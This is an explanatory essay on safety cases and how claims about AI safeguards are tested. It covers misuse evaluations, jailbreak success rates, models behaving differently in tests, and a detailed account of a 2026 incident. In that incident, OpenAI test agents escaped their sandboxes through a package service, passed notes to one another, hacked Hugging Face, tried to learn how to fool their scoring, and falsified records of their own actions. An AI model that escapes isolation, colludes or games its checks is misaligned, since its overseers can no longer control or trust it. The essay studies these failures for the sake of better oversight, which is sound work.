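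In an example from Koopman (2021), the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians rests on smaller claims that it detects them, steers around them, and stops if it can't steer around them. Suppose the safety case depends on the front camera missing at most 1% of nearby pedestrians, a rate the other sensors can make up for. The company can check this every week by counting the pedestrians that the other sensors detected and the camera missed.

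In a normal week, the fleet passes 10,000 pedestrians and the camera misses 60 of them. In the first wet week of November it misses 180, mostly after dark. That is far above the safety case's limit of 100, or 1%, and too many to be chance. The company should stop the vehicles from driving in the rain after dark and look for the cause. It should also review every claim that relied on the 1% limit. Before lifting the restriction, it has to fix the camera or show that the vehicle is safe at the higher miss rate, and repeat the affected tests.

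This indicator works without anyone getting hurt, but it can't count pedestrians whom every sensor missed, and they are the ones in most danger. If rain affects all the sensors at once, the indicator could make the system look safer than it is. The safety case therefore needs an argument that the chosen indicators cover the assumptions that matter. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) found no published pattern for using such indicators in a safety case.

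### When the warning comes too late

Some claims are about harm itself, so accidents are the evidence against them. Suppose a safety case allows one serious collision per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet drives that far in a year. Koopman and Kane explain that one collision doesn't necessarily disprove the claim, because it may be the one the safety case allowed for. The company has to look at the whole fleet's record.

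To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%, the company has to set the threshold at four serious collisions. A fleet three times as dangerous as the safety case allowed would average about three a year. It would have four or more in a given year only about 35% of the time, so it would probably go through the first year without triggering the indicator.

A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms, which is probably a good trade when the alternative is more injuries. The company should also investigate the first collision, whatever the threshold. A single crash is weak evidence about the overall rate, but it can disprove a specific claim, such as that the vehicle recognises people in wheelchairs.

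Indicators of problems that occur earlier are even better, and an operator can look for them in its record of assumptions. The chemical plant could log the heating rate in every batch and investigate if the new catalyst speeds up the reaction more than expected, long before a vessel overheats. But this works only for assumptions that somebody has identified and can measure before an accident. Ariane 5's measuring units worked normally for the first 36 seconds, and the first sign of the false assumption was the failure that destroyed the rocket.

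## How claims about AI safeguards are tested

The Ariane 5 project could have tested its software against the rocket's flight path. Companies that build general-purpose AI models have no such definite set of conditions to test against, because people can ask a model almost anything and developers discover many of its abilities only after training it. These companies still claim that certain controls will keep their models from causing serious harm.

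The best-known control is *refusal training*, in which developers train a model to decline dangerous requests. Companies also run misuse filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. People or other programs monitor what a model does and can ban a user or stop a task. Isolation matters mostly inside the company, where developers test a model in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that should keep it from reaching the internet or other systems.

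Companies describe these controls in safety frameworks, which are standing policies on dangerous abilities and the safeguards required for them. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model card with test results for that version. A few companies have published reports on incidents in which a control failed. These reports can be the most informative, since nobody chose the conditions to suit the control.

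### Testing a misuse safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing these safeguards.

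The plan starts with what the safeguard has to achieve. Suppose a company's AI assistant knows enough about computers to help someone disable shutdown systems like the one at the chemical plant. An evaluation might go like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Someone with ordinary programming skills and a month to spare can't get a working attack from the assistant |
| Safeguard | Refusal training, a filter on answers, and bans for accounts that keep asking |
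| Evidence plan | Ten testers with ordinary accounts get 20 working days each, and one working attack counts as a failure |
| Attack | The testers try anything an ordinary user could try, with all the safeguards switched on |
| Result | Nine testers fail, and one succeeds on day 12 after losing four accounts |
| Reassessment | The company repairs the filter, repeats the attack with variants, and tests again whenever the model or filter changes |

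Because one tester succeeded, the safeguard did not meet the requirement as written. If the company had written the requirement after seeing the results, it could have allowed attackers a week instead of a month and reported a pass. So an assessor should check when the company wrote the requirement, and whether a month is realistic for the attackers it is worried about.

Even a clean result would measure only how much effort the testers spent without success. The company wants to know whether having to spend that much effort would stop the people who might do harm. A test report alone doesn't tell a company what to do, so UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers an example safety case for misuse safeguards. In the shutdown example, the safety case would need evidence that the red team can't supply about how many people might attempt an attack and how many would give up after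 losing four accounts.

### What companies' frameworks promise

A company would naturally write down its requirements in its safety framework, before anyone runs a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scale ran from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). Overall, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

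Four of the criteria are directly relevant to whether a company has shown that its controls work. Two of these concern *loss-of-control measures*, which are meant to keep a model from acting against its developers' intentions.

| Criterion | Highest score | Median | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that security measures are sufficient | 50% (Amazon) | 10% | 8 |
| Evidence that misuse safeguards are sufficient | 25% (six companies) | 17.5% | 6 |
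| Evidence that loss-of-control measures are sufficient | 50% (OpenAI) | 0% | 11 |
| Stated assumptions behind loss-of-control measures | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10% | 10 |

Even the highest scores look generous. Google DeepMind scored 50% for acknowledging that loss-of-control measures depend on assumptions, such as those about a model's tendencies, but it didn't list the assumptions behind any particular measure. Meta came second on that criterion with 25%. OpenAI scored 50% on evidence for describing what a safe model would be like, for example that it could not carry out certain tasks by itself. Stelling and colleagues note that this description is closer to a goal than a measurable threshold, and it isn't evidence that any measure meets the goal.

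Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers, so a company could have tested a safeguard thoroughly and still scored zero. A company could also score points for a promise it didn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. They graded whether a company described a process, not whether the process was any good. Another reader might give 25% where they gave 50%, but they published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them.

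The graders' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the grading. The low scores are good evidence that outsiders had little to check, but much weaker evidence of how well the controls work.

No company had set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, that "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) should succeed less than 1% of the time. That would be an improvement, but the target also needs to specify how many times an attacker may try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

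Bans would help. If each failed attempt also has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is only about 17%. But an attacker who can open five accounts has about a 60% chance. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these figures may be too low. A company that wants to claim credit for bans therefore has to test how easily a banned user can return.

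### Why behaviour in tests may not carry over to use

A developer can't try every request people might make, so many tests use another language model to play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer service tasks for a shop. The success rate of the AI system under test varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. UK AISI found that questions from real people were far more diverse than machine-written ones. A filter might therefore block ten thousand machine-written requests that are all variations on a few ideas, which would be much weaker evidence that it works than blocking ten thousand varied requests.

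Anthropic warns that a model may also behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. The plant's shutdown program can't distinguish a technician's false signal of 165°C from a real one, but a language model can detect clues such as an implausible company name. If the model does behave differently, further tests of the same kind will mostly show how it behaves in tests rather than in ordinary use.

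Another clue is who the user seems to be. Some coding assistants automatically give the model the user's email address. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether the user's apparent identity changes what models do. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

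They gave each identity the same four kinds of task, in which the model's response should not depend on who is asking. The model had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

On average, the effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Anthropic's Claude models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard problems. They also scored answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. They refused borderline requests about as often as they did for ordinary users.

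Some individual differences were much larger. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to show suspicion of borderline requests from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely to with Emily Bender, a linguist. The most extreme results among 280 people will usually include some luck, but Askell's effect on Claude's confidence was nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary users' average, and 22 of 24 models from several companies also reported lower confidence with her. In a full repeat with a different model, GLM-5.2, other people had the largest effects and Askell ranked 45th.

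The similar refusal rates are reassuring about safeguards, and Zhong and colleagues say the effects they found are not obviously harmful. The study is better evidence of a gap in testing, since many evaluations use invented names and companies and would miss any behaviour that depends on recognising a real person. Reading the model's reasoning would seldom reveal such behaviour, because the models explicitly mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials in the main experiment. Testers could add realistic identities to their tests, but they can't try everyone a model might recognise.

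### The isolation that failed in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that can use software tools and work through long tasks by itself. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws. To see the agents' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, so safety depended heavily on isolation and monitoring.

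OpenAI intended the agents to work without direct internet access, but let them install software from a shared internal package service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but that, as they understand it, nobody had explicitly designed the service to keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through it, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

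OpenAI's technical report explains the purpose of each part of the isolation, but its description of the environment cites no test in which anyone tried to get out through the package service. The company had some security testing, because its new plans build on "existing security validation and red-teaming processes", but it is unclear what those tests covered. OpenAI says its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time", which explains why it chose them but doesn't show that they worked.

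OpenAI was relying on four assumptions, and events had disproved all but the last of them before the tests restarted on July 7.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents without direct internet access can't reach the internet | Agents reached it through the package service by May 26 |
| Agents in separate sandboxes can't communicate | Agents were leaving each other notes by mid-May |
| Staff will stop a dangerous test after an alert | An alert on June 27 led staff to the test, but they let it continue |
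| The repairs of July 5 and 6 restored the isolation | Agents reached the internet again on July 8 |

The last assumption probably mattered most. On July 5, after the package service had crashed, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents then found a different flaw. The repairs dealt with routes that agents had already used, much as AECL responded to the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton by repairing the switch it suspected. OpenAI needed evidence that no other route through the service would work, or a sandbox that didn't depend on the service.

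An internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. If the isolation had been listed as an assumption with a named owner, the team would have known whom to tell, and that person would have had good reason to keep the tests closed.

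OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models, too, hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody has published how many similar tests ended without an escape, so these cases don't give a failure rate.

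### Would the other safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that its other controls would have caught the attack. It says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products also made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

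These results are useful, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. The company says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If its current monitoring benefited from that work, replaying the July attack is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. New kinds of misbehaviour would make a harder test, especially if people outside the monitoring team chose them. OpenAI would also have to report how often the monitor raises false alarms, because staff who get hundreds of them may start to ignore real ones.

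An alert is also useless unless someone acts on it, as the events of June 27 show. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It could test this the way central banks test the night shift, by staging an unannounced escape and timing how quickly the staff on duty respond.

### Who gets to check

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their experience shows how much outsiders can learn and how much they depend on the company.

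OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work. After they objected that this was incomplete, OpenAI used a simple search to select 1,196 more, with some overlap. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that their collection covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. Tracing a random sample like this is a good check when a company selects the evidence, and any outside assessor could do the same.

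Wijk and colleagues also explained the attack somewhat differently from OpenAI. OpenAI emphasised that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Agents had also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions and succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. An assessor who relies on such records therefore needs a copy that the agents can't change.

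Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the formal start of the period, but say that virtually all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents during training were out of scope. The investigators therefore couldn't establish how OpenAI had tested its isolation, or whether the new version would work.

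OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Most of the material was too long for people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

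A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, which investigates air accidents. The investigators were grateful for the access they had and thought it set a good precedent. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

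I think the investigation was worthwhile and the critic is right about its terms. A company that sets the scope can leave out the question its claim depends on, even if every published sentence is true. Few companies have promised better terms, and all 12 in Stelling and colleagues' review scored zero for committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, although a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

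Outside testers need reliable isolation too. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees with them on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. It published this plan with an account of a report it received from UK AISI on August 3 about a routine cybersecurity evaluation. In October, UK AISI described security changes to its own tests and the work that remained.

### Two views of AI safety cases

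Some researchers hope that safety cases can bring this scattered evidence together, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They object most strongly to cases that try to justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing wrong with it. In their view, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step among many.

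They want an AI safety case to begin before training and continue until the company retires the model. Their own example covers the dangers that a model could deceive its developers or help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the developer provides evidence about training, release and later use. They also criticise an earlier example that cites evidence for its claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but does not explain why that evidence is enough.

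The July incident supports their main point. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so no one would have written a safety case for its release. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. A safety case that began with training would have given someone a reason to look for this earlier.

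*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from how AI differs from older technology. A traditional safety case assumes that engineers built the system to a specification. But AI developers often discover what a model can do after training, and there may be no agreed right answer to judge it against. A supplier may also update its model without telling the businesses that use it.

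Lee and colleagues offer standard types of claim, argument and evidence, with templates for common problems. They propose linking claims to live measurements and updating the safety case after each round of design or testing. The measurements are most useful when a supplier changes the model without announcing it, because the operator can't carry out an impact analysis of a change it doesn't know about. A sudden shift in the measurements might at least show that something has changed.

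When there are no known right answers to test against, one of their templates compares the new system with the one it replaces. This is practical, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a plant's engineers and an AI reviewer each miss 5% of dangerous design changes. The AI is "no worse" by that measure, even if the engineers miss only minor changes and the AI misses the ones that could burst the vessel. The old system may also not have been good enough to begin with.

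The two proposals are partly compatible. Lee and colleagues also want work on the safety case to begin at the design stage, and Feakins and colleagues accept that some traditional methods will be hard to apply to AI. A developer could combine the hazard analysis from one with the plan for updates from the other. Neither proposal includes evidence that it prevents accidents, a gap Habli identified in traditional safety cases in 2021.

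### What EU and US rules require

A British nuclear operator must satisfy ONR with its safety case before it can run a plant. The AI rules that Stelling and colleagues describe rely mainly on company frameworks. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

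California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

A framework is evidence of what a company intends to do. An auditor might use it to support a finding about a control's design, but would need test results and records to find that the control operated. Tying fines to a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. If a company promised only "appropriate" isolation in its framework, California might find it hard to fine the company even after its agents had escaped.
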